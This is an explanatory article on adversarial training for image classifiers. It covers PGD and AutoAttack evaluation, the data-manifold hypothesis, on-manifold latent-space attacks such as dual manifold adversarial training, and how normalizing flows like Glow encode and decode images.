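# Normalizing flows and on-manifold perturbations in adversarial training

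## Adversarial training and the idea of a data manifold

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An algorithm alters each training example to provoke a mistake, and the classifier learns from the altered version. Most work on the method concerns image classifiers, and the alterations are usually small changes to pixel values. Some researchers instead convert an image into a latent code, the list of numbers from which a generative model produces that image, then change the code and turn it back into an image. A normalizing flow is a generative model that runs in both directions, so it can do both conversions, and a small line of research uses flows for this purpose. These researchers hope that the altered images stay close to real ones, and that training on them reduces accuracy on unaltered images less than training on pixel changes does and protects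 against more kinds of attack.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image x and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. The change can be invisible to a person, and the classifier often assigns the wrong label with high confidence, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

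Any claim that a classifier resists attack must specify the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as all valid images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a distance measure, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

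The usual distances are L∞ and L2. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Image files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The common L∞ budget ε = 8/255 therefore allows every value to change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

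Changing every value by the full 8 levels gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, which exceeds an L2 budget of 1. Switching one colour value from fully off to fully on, with the rest unchanged, stays within that L2 budget but exceeds the L∞ budget. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, which matters later, when a classifier trained against L∞ changes is tested on L2 ones.

### Training on the worst case

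Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, y is the true label, δ is the alteration, and Δ is the set of alterations within the budget. The loss 𝓛 grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The maximization finds the allowed alteration that produces the highest loss for each image. The minimization then finds the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible on average over the data.

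In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images using the current classifier and taking one ordinary training step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this procedure for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, and an attack finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

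The attack itself is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the return to the allowed set. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels. Take three pixel values partway through such an attack, with made-up numbers:

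| Original value | Allowed range | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.03 | 129 | 128 |
| 200 | 192 to 208 | 195 | −0.0004 | 193 | 193 |
| 252 | 244 to 255 | 254 | +0.2 | 256 | 255 |

The first value exceeds its budget, so the attack moves it back by one level. The third reaches the limit of what an image file can store. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the second value moves as far as the others although its gradient is tiny. The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats.

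A hill-climbing search like this could easily get stuck on a poor answer. To see whether it did, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Measuring robust accuracy

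Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images altered by a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had 87.3% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven-step PGD, and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Every such figure is an upper limit on the true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is.

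Croce and Hein showed how much plain PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. They traced its failures to its fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One published model kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but 40.22% when other attacks were added.

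Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the classifier's raw scores are scaled up or down
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all

A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD was therefore roughly right for their own classifier but badly wrong for several later defences.

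Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and the field has largely used it that way. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each defence model's accuracy under AutoAttack, and it covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Defences with only PGD results deserve more caution.

### Lost accuracy and unseen attacks

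Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation budget grows. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports 86.7% with ordinary training, 83.9% with training against L∞ changes of 4 levels, 79.8% at 8 levels and 70.8% at 32.

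Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which robustness requires giving up some accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are almost pure noise, each with an average shifted by a tiny amount η towards the label. A classifier that averages these weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who may shift every feature by 2η can reverse all the weak features' average shifts, so the classifier then predicts the wrong label. For any classifier on this problem with clean error rate e, robust accuracy is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy thus has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

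Researchers dispute how closely real images resemble the toy problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attacker in the toy problem can change an input's true label. The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data.

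The other complaint is that robustness carries over poorly to unseen attacks, meaning attacks of a type not used in training. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 against one type of alteration at a time and then tested it against several. Besides L∞ and L2 changes they used spatial attacks, which bend the image slightly, and recolouring attacks, which shift its colours. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with AutoAttack for L∞ (budget 8/255) and L2 (budget 1):

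| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Adversarial training against one type of perturbation protects unevenly against others. L∞ training protects against recolouring nearly as well as recolouring training itself, but barely protects against bending. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic warping sometimes reduced robustness to other changes.

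Beyond a certain point, increasing the perturbation budget in adversarial training can make a model more robust to the training attack but less robust to others. Kang and colleagues tested their models on six attacks absent from training, including warping, simulated fog and simulated snow. A score of 100 meant that a model did as well as adversarial training against the attack being tested. Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 levels to 32 increased the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. An ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 on the unseen attacks, so adversarial training still gave some protection against them.

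Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against four attacks together, using the worst of the four for each image. The classifier withstood all four on only 21.4% of test images, and its accuracy was 1.1% against a stronger attack not used in training.

*Generalist++* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence but treats both problems as persistent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness. The same two problems motivated *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which looked for better training examples in the geometry of the data.

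### The data manifold

A greyscale image of a printed 6, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 numbers, and so a single point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every other point in that space looks like television static. As the 6 rotates slowly, its pixel values change and the point moves along a curve, where the angle alone gives the position of each image. If the size of the digit varies too, the curve widens into a surface with two coordinates. The surface bends, so a straight line between two images on it can leave the surface. For example, the midpoint between an upright 6 and a 6 turned by 40 degrees, found by averaging their pixel values, is a faint double exposure that no combination of angle and size can produce.

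The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real images in general lie in or near a thin, curved region of image space, called the data manifold, which has far fewer coordinates than there are pixels. People can name these coordinates for a printed digit, but not for photographs of dogs. For such photographs the hypothesis remains an assumption, though a generative model may learn an approximation of the region from examples.

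An off-manifold perturbation adds a change δ directly to the pixels, giving x + δ, without constraining the result to stay near the data. A PGD attack on the printed 6 adds faint noise to its plain background that no printed digit has. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples for simple images like this leave the manifold at almost a right angle.

An on-manifold perturbation changes the latent code instead. Let G be the decoder of a generative model, the part that turns a code z into an image. The altered image is G(z + λ), where λ is the change to the code and a latent budget η limits its size. Whatever the code, the output of G is an image that G can generate, so a change of code slides the image along the region the model has learned. For a small change,

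$$G(z+\lambda) \approx G(z) + J\lambda$$

where J is the table of derivatives that records how each pixel responds to each entry of the code. Every column of J is a direction along the surface, and Jλ is a mixture of those directions.

In the example, the code is the angle. Changing it from 10 to 13 degrees leaves the background unchanged but changes some pixels at the edge of the stroke by far more than the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The result is still a good printed 6. The latent budget also has to be small, because rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. "On-manifold" always means on the model's version of the manifold, so if G has learned the data badly, its outputs can be poor images.

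Adversarial training carries over with the search moved to the code. Lau and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|<\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)),\,y_i\big)$$

and PGD works as before, except that the gradient now passes back through the decoder to λ.

The formula needs a code z_i for each training image, but the training set contains only images and labels. Suppose a scanned 6 has an ink blot beside it. If angle and size are the only coordinates, no code reproduces the scan. The nearest match is a clean 6, so the attack starts from an image without the blot, and the classifier trains on something other than the image it was given. On-manifold training on real images therefore depends on how faithfully the model can encode them. Lau and colleagues explicitly require every image x to have a latent code z with G(z) = x.

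## On-manifold training with approximate generators

The first researchers to run adversarial training in latent space used generative models that could encode an image only roughly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses an encoder to compress an image into a short code and a decoder to rebuild the image from that code, with some loss of detail. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. GAN images are usually sharper, but a GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a particular photograph requires a search.

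### Robustness on the manifold as generalization

Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained a separate VAE-GAN, which is a GAN with an added encoder, for each class. A model trained only on sixes should generate only sixes, so the label should stay correct when an attack changes the latent code. They had criticized the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues for letting the attacker change an image's true label, and class-specific models guard against this.

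Their paper defends four claims:

- Ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold.
- Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
- Adversarial examples on the manifold are generalization errors, and training on them improves generalization, meaning accuracy on new images.
- Robustness to ordinary attacks and generalization do not necessarily conflict.

Most of the case for latent-space training rests on the link between on-manifold adversarial examples and generalization errors. Test error is the chance that a classifier mislabels a new image from the same source as the training data. An on-manifold adversarial example is a mislabeled image that the source could have produced, so a large enough test set would turn up the same mistakes. Training on these examples resembles collecting extra data where the classifier is weak, so clean accuracy should rise. Ordinary adversarial examples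 contain noise that real images lack, and a classifier could in principle learn to handle them without changing its answers on real images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a model can be both robust and accurate, though they add that the degree of each varies with the architecture and training method.

Low test error does not guarantee on-manifold robustness, because test error is an average, while robustness depends on the worst image near each starting point. A classifier that errs on 1% of the manifold can still have an error within the allowed perturbation of almost every image.

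To test the claims without relying on a learned model, Stutz and colleagues made a synthetic dataset of the letters A to J in many typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters is the decoder and its settings are the codes, so every image has a known code that reproduces it exactly. For real images, they had to use learned models (VAE-GANs), which they applied to EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, credit on-manifold training with better generalization on all three, but object that such images contain little texture and are therefore poor evidence about ordinary photographs.

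### Reconstruction error

Suppose a model finds the code z for a photograph x, and an attack then changes the code by λ. The difference between the attacked image and the photograph has two parts:

$$G(z+\lambda)-x=\big[G(z+\lambda)-G(z)\big]+\big[G(z)-x\big]$$

The first bracket is the change that the attack chose, which the latent budget limits. The second is the reconstruction error, which has no such limit and remains even when λ is zero. The classifier therefore learns from reconstructions but has to label photographs at test time. The second bracket is zero for the synthetic letters but almost never for a VAE or a GAN.

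These generators cannot reproduce most photographs exactly, partly because their codes have far fewer entries than an image has values. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic photographs, starts from a code of 512 entries, and the VAE-GAN settings that Stutz and colleagues published for faces use 25. The images such a generator can produce, called its range, therefore form a thin surface in image space, and almost every photograph lies at least slightly off it. The encoder or the search may also miss the code that best matches a photograph. A VAE has a further source of error, because its training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the codes close to a simple distribution, which leaves some blur.

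Training on a generator's output can also reduce accuracy. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on adversarial images from an earlier generative method lowered clean accuracy by 1.3% on MNIST, 1.4% on SVHN and 1.1% on CelebA. Training on images from the paper's own method raised accuracy, so the effect depends on how the images are generated.

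### Searching a generator's range

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, avoided the need for a code for each training image. Their attack starts from no photograph at all. It searches the generator's range for two codes whose images look nearly alike but receive very different outputs from the classifier:

$$\max_{z,z'}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z)),f_\theta(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\rho+2\varepsilon$$

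Here ρ is an allowance for reconstruction error, chosen so that every real image lies within ρ of some image in the range. Let x be a real image and x′ an altered version within ε of it. Some generated image G(z) lies within ρ of x, so x′ lies within ρ + ε of the range, and some G(z′) lies within ρ + ε of x′. By the triangle inequality through x and x′, the distance between G(z) and G(z′) is at most ρ + ε + (ρ + ε), which is the limit in the formula. A poor generator needs a large ρ, so the search may pair images that really are different and make the classifier too conservative.

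Jalal and colleagues argue that a classifier that gives the same label to any two nearby generated images is also robust near real images. But their argument relies on the triangle inequality, which bounds only the distances between images, not the changes in the classifier's output. A classifier could therefore be consistent throughout the generator's range and still misclassify a photograph just outside it.

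In practice they combined generated pairs with ordinary adversarial training. They first used ordinary PGD to train an MNIST classifier against L2 changes of up to 1.5. They then found 50 pairs with a VAE, took one small training step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together, and ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. About ten rounds of this produced the final classifier. On the original test images, its accuracy against 40-step PGD was 96.26%, compared with 89.93% for ordinary adversarial training. At a budget of 2.5, the figures were 95.21% and 76.09%.

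These results come only from PGD attacks. Accuracy falls by barely one point as the budget grows by two thirds, which can be a sign that the attack is failing. But the test images were real, so the robustness figures do not depend on those images being easy for the VAE to reproduce.

The generator's flaws still affected training. With too many generated pairs, the classifier overfitted to the generator's artifacts, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance. Reconstruction error appeared again in an experiment on faces, where Jalal and colleagues attacked a gender classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest image in the generator's range. The search produced pairs of very similar faces. Without the replacement step, the classifier labeled the two faces differently in 57% of the valid pairs, but the complete system did so in none. The researchers attributed this to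 imperfect projection, since the system did not recover the same image it received.

### A dataset made to fit its generator

Lin and colleagues changed the data to suit the generator. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad classes of ImageNet and trained a StyleGAN on photographs of these classes. StyleGAN first converts its 512-entry code into a style code w, from which a synthesis network g produces the image. Lin and colleagues used an extended version of the style code, which is easier to fit to a given photograph. For each photograph x_i they then searched for the code whose image came closest:

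$$w_i=\arg\min_w\;\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(w),x_i\big)+\|g(w)-x_i\|_1$$

LPIPS is a learned measure of how similar two images look to a person, and the second term adds up the differences in pixel values. Finally, they replaced each photograph with its reconstruction g(w_i), kept the label, and called the resulting dataset On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet). Each image has a known code that reproduces it exactly, as in the synthetic letters, but the images have the varied textures, lighting and poses of photographs. The reconstructions lose some fine detail. Lau and colleagues later used the same dataset in their own experiments.

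The training method is dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT). It minimizes the sum of an image-space loss and a latent-space loss:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\Big\}$$

At each training step the algorithm makes two altered copies of an image. In one copy PGD changes only the pixels, by at most ε = 4/255 each. In the other it changes only the entries of the code, by at most η = 0.02 each. PGD takes five steps for each copy, and the classifier then trains on both together.

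Lin and colleagues compared DMAT with training on each kind of change alone, using the same network, a ResNet-50. The figures are accuracies in per cent on OM-ImageNet's test images, and both attacks take 50 steps:

| Trained on | Clean | L∞ pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered images | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| pixel changes | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| latent changes, one step | 80.8 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
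| latent changes, five steps | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| both (DMAT) | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by up to six points, as Stutz and colleagues had predicted, but it gave almost no protection against pixel perturbations, and pixel training gave little protection against latent perturbations. Compared with pixel training, DMAT lost one point of L∞ robustness and gained almost five points of clean accuracy.

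The results in the table also count against strictly equating on-manifold robustness with generalization. Five-step latent training produced the classifier that was most robust on the manifold, but one-step training produced the most accurate one. Compared with ordinary training, pixel training made the classifier slightly more robust to latent attacks but slightly less accurate.

Against unseen attacks, DMAT did better than either method alone on all seven that Lin and colleagues tried. Elastic attacks warp the image, Gabor attacks add striped noise, and JPEG attacks alter the data in an image's compressed form. L1 attacks limit the sum of all pixel changes:

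| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent training, five steps | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Snow | 46.4 | 28.4 | 51.2 |
| Elastic | 50.3 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Gabor | 50.4 | 5.2 | 51.6 |
| JPEG | 10.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| L2 | 42.0 | 5.9 | 51.4 |
| L1 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

The gain over pixel training ranges from about one point for Gabor noise to twelve for fog. Experiments in the supplement to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* help separate the contributions of the two losses. Cutting the latent budget to a quarter lowered DMAT's accuracy under fog from 31.8% to 22.4% but left its accuracy under Gabor noise near 50%. Cutting the pixel budget to a quarter lowered accuracy under Gabor noise from 51.6% to 24.4%, but accuracy under fog fell by less than three points. The latent loss seems to help most against changes that affect the whole scene, and much of the protection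 against fine-grained noise still comes from pixel training.

Within the range tested, a larger budget for the latent attack also raised DMAT's clean accuracy, from 76.2% at η = 0.005 to 78.0% at η = 0.02, while a larger budget for the pixel attack lowered it.

Lin and colleagues also added the latent loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images. Clean accuracy rose from 69.9% to 73.2%, and accuracy against L2 attacks rose from 46.4% to 55.1%. But accuracy against the L∞ attack fell from 46.1% to 42.6%, a larger drop than with plain adversarial training, and accuracy against snow and Gabor attacks fell by about a point.

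Lin and colleagues' evaluation of L∞ robustness is limited because it used three attacks that all follow the classifier's gradients and did not include AutoAttack. They counted an image as robust only if all three attacks failed. DMAT scored 36.7% on this measure and pixel training 38.8%. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* doubted that the defence works at all but considered OM-ImageNet an interesting new way to study the manifold hypothesis.

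### From reconstructions back to photographs

OM-ImageNet removes reconstruction error from the experiment by removing the photographs. A deployed classifier would still receive photographs, so Lin and colleagues also tested their models on the originals of the 7,200 test images. Clean accuracy fell for every model:

| Trained on | Reconstructions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered images | 74.7 | 67.2 |
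| pixel changes | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| latent changes, one step | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| latent changes, five steps | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| both (DMAT) | 78.0 | 74.7 |

In the first row, an ordinary classifier lost 7.5 points from the mismatch alone, without any attack. Adversarial training of any kind reduced this drop, and the models trained on one-step latent changes had the smallest drop.

DMAT kept most of its advantage over pixel training against unseen attacks when photographs replaced reconstructions. It scored 36.3% against fog, compared with 23.3% for pixel training, and 48.4% against L2 attacks, compared with 39.7%. It was slightly worse than pixel training against Gabor noise, and its deficit against the L∞ attack grew from one point to almost three. For all four adversarially trained models, the paper's L1 results for photographs and reconstructions are identical to two decimal places. This looks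 like a copying error, so the L1 results are poor evidence for either set of images.

Lin and colleagues trained all five classifiers on GAN reconstructions and report none trained on the original photographs, so their results do not show whether replacing the photographs with reconstructions would improve accuracy.

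## How a normalizing flow encodes and decodes an image

A normalizing flow's encoder is the exact inverse of its decoder, so encoding a photograph and decoding the result gives back the same photograph, apart from rounding errors. Lin and colleagues had to replace their photographs to remove reconstruction error, but researchers who use a normalizing flow can keep the originals.

The decoder G is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, each of which has an inverse:

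$$x = G_1(G_2(\cdots G_K(z)\cdots))$$

To encode an image, the model undoes the layers one at a time, starting with G₁. The image x is h₀, the result of undoing G₁ is h₁, and so on until h_K, which is the latent code z. Each layer outputs as many numbers as it takes in, so a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 colour values, has a code of 3,072 numbers.

### The density of an image

A flow begins with a simple probability distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian whose entries are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Drawing a code at random and decoding it gives a random image, so the decoder defines a distribution over images. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of that distribution.

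Take a code of one number and the decoder G(z) = 2z + 3. Codes between 0.5 and 0.6 become outputs between 4.0 and 4.2. The new interval has the same probability but is twice as wide, so the density there is half as high. With many numbers, the decoder turns a tiny cube of codes into a tiny slanted box, and a determinant gives the ratio of their volumes:

$$p_X(x)=p_Z\big(G^{-1}(x)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

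The factor p_Z(G⁻¹(x)) is the density of the image's code, which is highest when the code is near the origin. The determinant measures how much the encoder expands or shrinks a small volume around x. In the one-number example, the determinant is ½.

The determinant for a chain of layers is the product of the determinants for the single layers, so their logarithms add up:

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(z)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|$$

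Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the layers to maximise the average of this quantity over the training images. For a standard Gaussian, log p_Z(z) equals −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so it is largest when the code z is at the origin. Maximising this term alone would push the encoder towards mapping every image to the origin. The log-determinants prevent this, because they fall towards minus infinity as the encoder shrinks volume towards zero.

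Training a flow needs no reconstruction term because the inverse is built into the layers. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) count this as a practical advantage because the flow's loss has no weights to tune, while a VAE-GAN's loss has three.

### A coupling layer by hand

The formula is useful only if each layer has a cheap inverse and a cheap determinant. For an arbitrary function of 3,072 numbers, the table of derivatives has more than nine million entries, and training would need its determinant for every layer and every image. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solved this with the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, copies x_a unchanged, and scales and shifts x_b by amounts that depend on x_a:

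$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=x_b\odot\exp\big(s(x_a)\big)+t(x_a)$$

Here s and t are neural networks, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the layer copies the first two numbers. Given (1, 2), let the networks return s = (0.693, −1.386) and t = (5, −1), which are made-up values. The exponentials of s are 2 and 0.25, so

- the third number becomes 3 × 2 + 5 = 11
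- the fourth becomes 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0

and the output is (1, 2, 11, 0).

The inverse pass starts from the layer's output, (1, 2, 11, 0). The layer left the first two numbers unchanged, so the networks compute the same s and t from them. The original third number is then (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 and the fourth is (0 + 1) / 0.25 = 4. Both passes run the networks forwards, so they can be deep convolutional networks with no inverse. The layer would still be invertible if they returned the same s and t for (1, 2) as for (50, −7).

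The table of derivatives for this layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\ *&*&2&0\\ *&*&0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The starred entries show how the copied numbers influence the other two through the networks, and they can be very complicated. But they don't affect the determinant, because every entry above the diagonal is zero and the determinant is therefore the product of the diagonal entries. Here that product is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the layer halves the volume. The log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s, or −0.693.

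In the simpler additive coupling layer, s is always zero, so the layer only shifts x_b. The shift preserves volume, so the log-determinant is 0.

### Glow

A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so a flow has to mix the values before the next coupling layer. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) builds an image flow by repeating a step of three operations, and both main papers on adversarial training with flows use this design.

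The flow represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of values called channels. The channels start as red, green and blue. Each step of the flow begins with activation normalization, which multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. Kingma and Dhariwal set these numbers so that each channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the first batch of images, then train them like any other parameters.

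The next step is an invertible 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channel values at every position by the same square matrix W. Decoding multiplies by W⁻¹. Earlier flows only reversed the order of the channels at this step. W can reverse them or blend them, and the model learns W during training. On a grid of height h and width w, the log-determinant is h · w · log |det W|, which takes little computation because W has only as many rows as there are channels. In Kingma and Dhariwal's comparison, the learned matrix fitted CIFAR-10 better than a reversal or a fixed random shuffle, and training took about 7% longer.

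The step ends with a coupling layer that copies half of the channels and changes the rest.

Glow also divides the code into levels, a design from Dinh and colleagues. Each level begins with a squeeze, which turns every 2 × 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels. This rearranges the values without changing them. After the level's steps, half of the channels become part of the finished code and the other half go on to the next level. At the last level, all the remaining channels become part of the code.

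For CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues used Kingma and Dhariwal's original settings, with 3 levels of 32 steps. Lau and colleagues used 4 levels of 8 steps. In a standard Glow, these settings divide the code of a 32 × 32 colour image as follows:

| Level | Positions × channels | Code entries, 3 levels | Code entries, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 × 16 × 12 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 8 × 8 × 24 | 768 | 768 |
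| 3 | 4 × 4 × 48 | 768 | 384 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 × 96 | none | 384 |
| Total | | 3,072 | 3,072 |

Yüksel and colleagues' flow has 96 steps and Lau and colleagues' has 32, so the two flows encode the same photograph differently. The same limit on the size of a latent perturbation may therefore allow different changes to the image in each flow.

### What the code controls

Kingma and Dhariwal trained a Glow model on 256 × 256 pixel celebrity portraits. They encoded pairs of real portraits and decoded points on the straight line between each pair's codes. Almost all of the decoded images looked like realistic faces. Kingma and Dhariwal also subtracted the average code of faces without a smile from the average code of faces with one. Moving a portrait's code along this difference changed the smile, although the flow was trained without the smile labels. Portraits are much more alike than CIFAR-10's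 images of aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, so both techniques may work less well on CIFAR-10.

The levels control different kinds of detail. Level-1 entries enter the decoder near the end, on the finest grid, so each mostly affects a small patch of the image. Entries from the last level pass through every step of the decoder, and in a four-level model they start on a 2 × 2 grid. Dinh and colleagues say that the levels that leave the encoder first represent local, fine-grained features.

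Lau and colleagues looked at what this means for an attack. They attacked one level of the code at a time and left the others alone:

$$\max_{\|\lambda_i\|_\infty<\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z_1,\ldots,z_i+\lambda_i,\ldots,z_4)),\,y\big)$$

In a picture of a leopard, changes at level 1 produced a pattern much like the noise from a pixel attack or the stripes from a Gabor attack. At higher levels, the pattern looked more and more like the leopard itself. Lau and colleagues suggest that an attack on the whole code adds these patterns together, which might be why training on such attacks protects against several kinds of alteration. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is a set of pictures. Training a separate classifier on attacks at each level would test it more directly. Half of the code belongs to level 1, so an attack that may change every entry by the same amount can make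 many noise-like changes.

### Where exactness stops

The one-to-one match between images and codes holds for arrays of real numbers, but image files store only whole numbers. A flow trained directly on these values can raise the likelihood without limit by placing an extremely narrow spike of density on each one, while learning nothing about images. Flow training therefore uses dequantization, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. A stored 120 might become 120.37. Rounding down recovers the stored value, so no information is lost.

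An altered code decodes to an image with fractional pixel values, some of which may fall below 0 or above 255. Lau and colleagues clip the attacked image to the valid range. Encoding the clipped image would generally not return the code that the attack chose.

Floating-point arithmetic causes a more serious problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) showed that a flow with an exact mathematical inverse can fail to invert on a computer. In the paper's simplest example, a flow repeats a coupling layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each repetition brings two inputs ten times closer together. After eight layers, inputs that started 1 apart differ by 0.00000001 and are barely distinguishable in single-precision arithmetic. The decoder has to multiply by 10 at each layer to undo this, so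 over eight layers it enlarges any rounding error in the encoded number a hundred million times.

In general, if encoding makes a rounding error δ and decoding adds another error δ′, then

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|\le \mathrm{Lip}(G)\,\|\delta\|+\|\delta'\|$$

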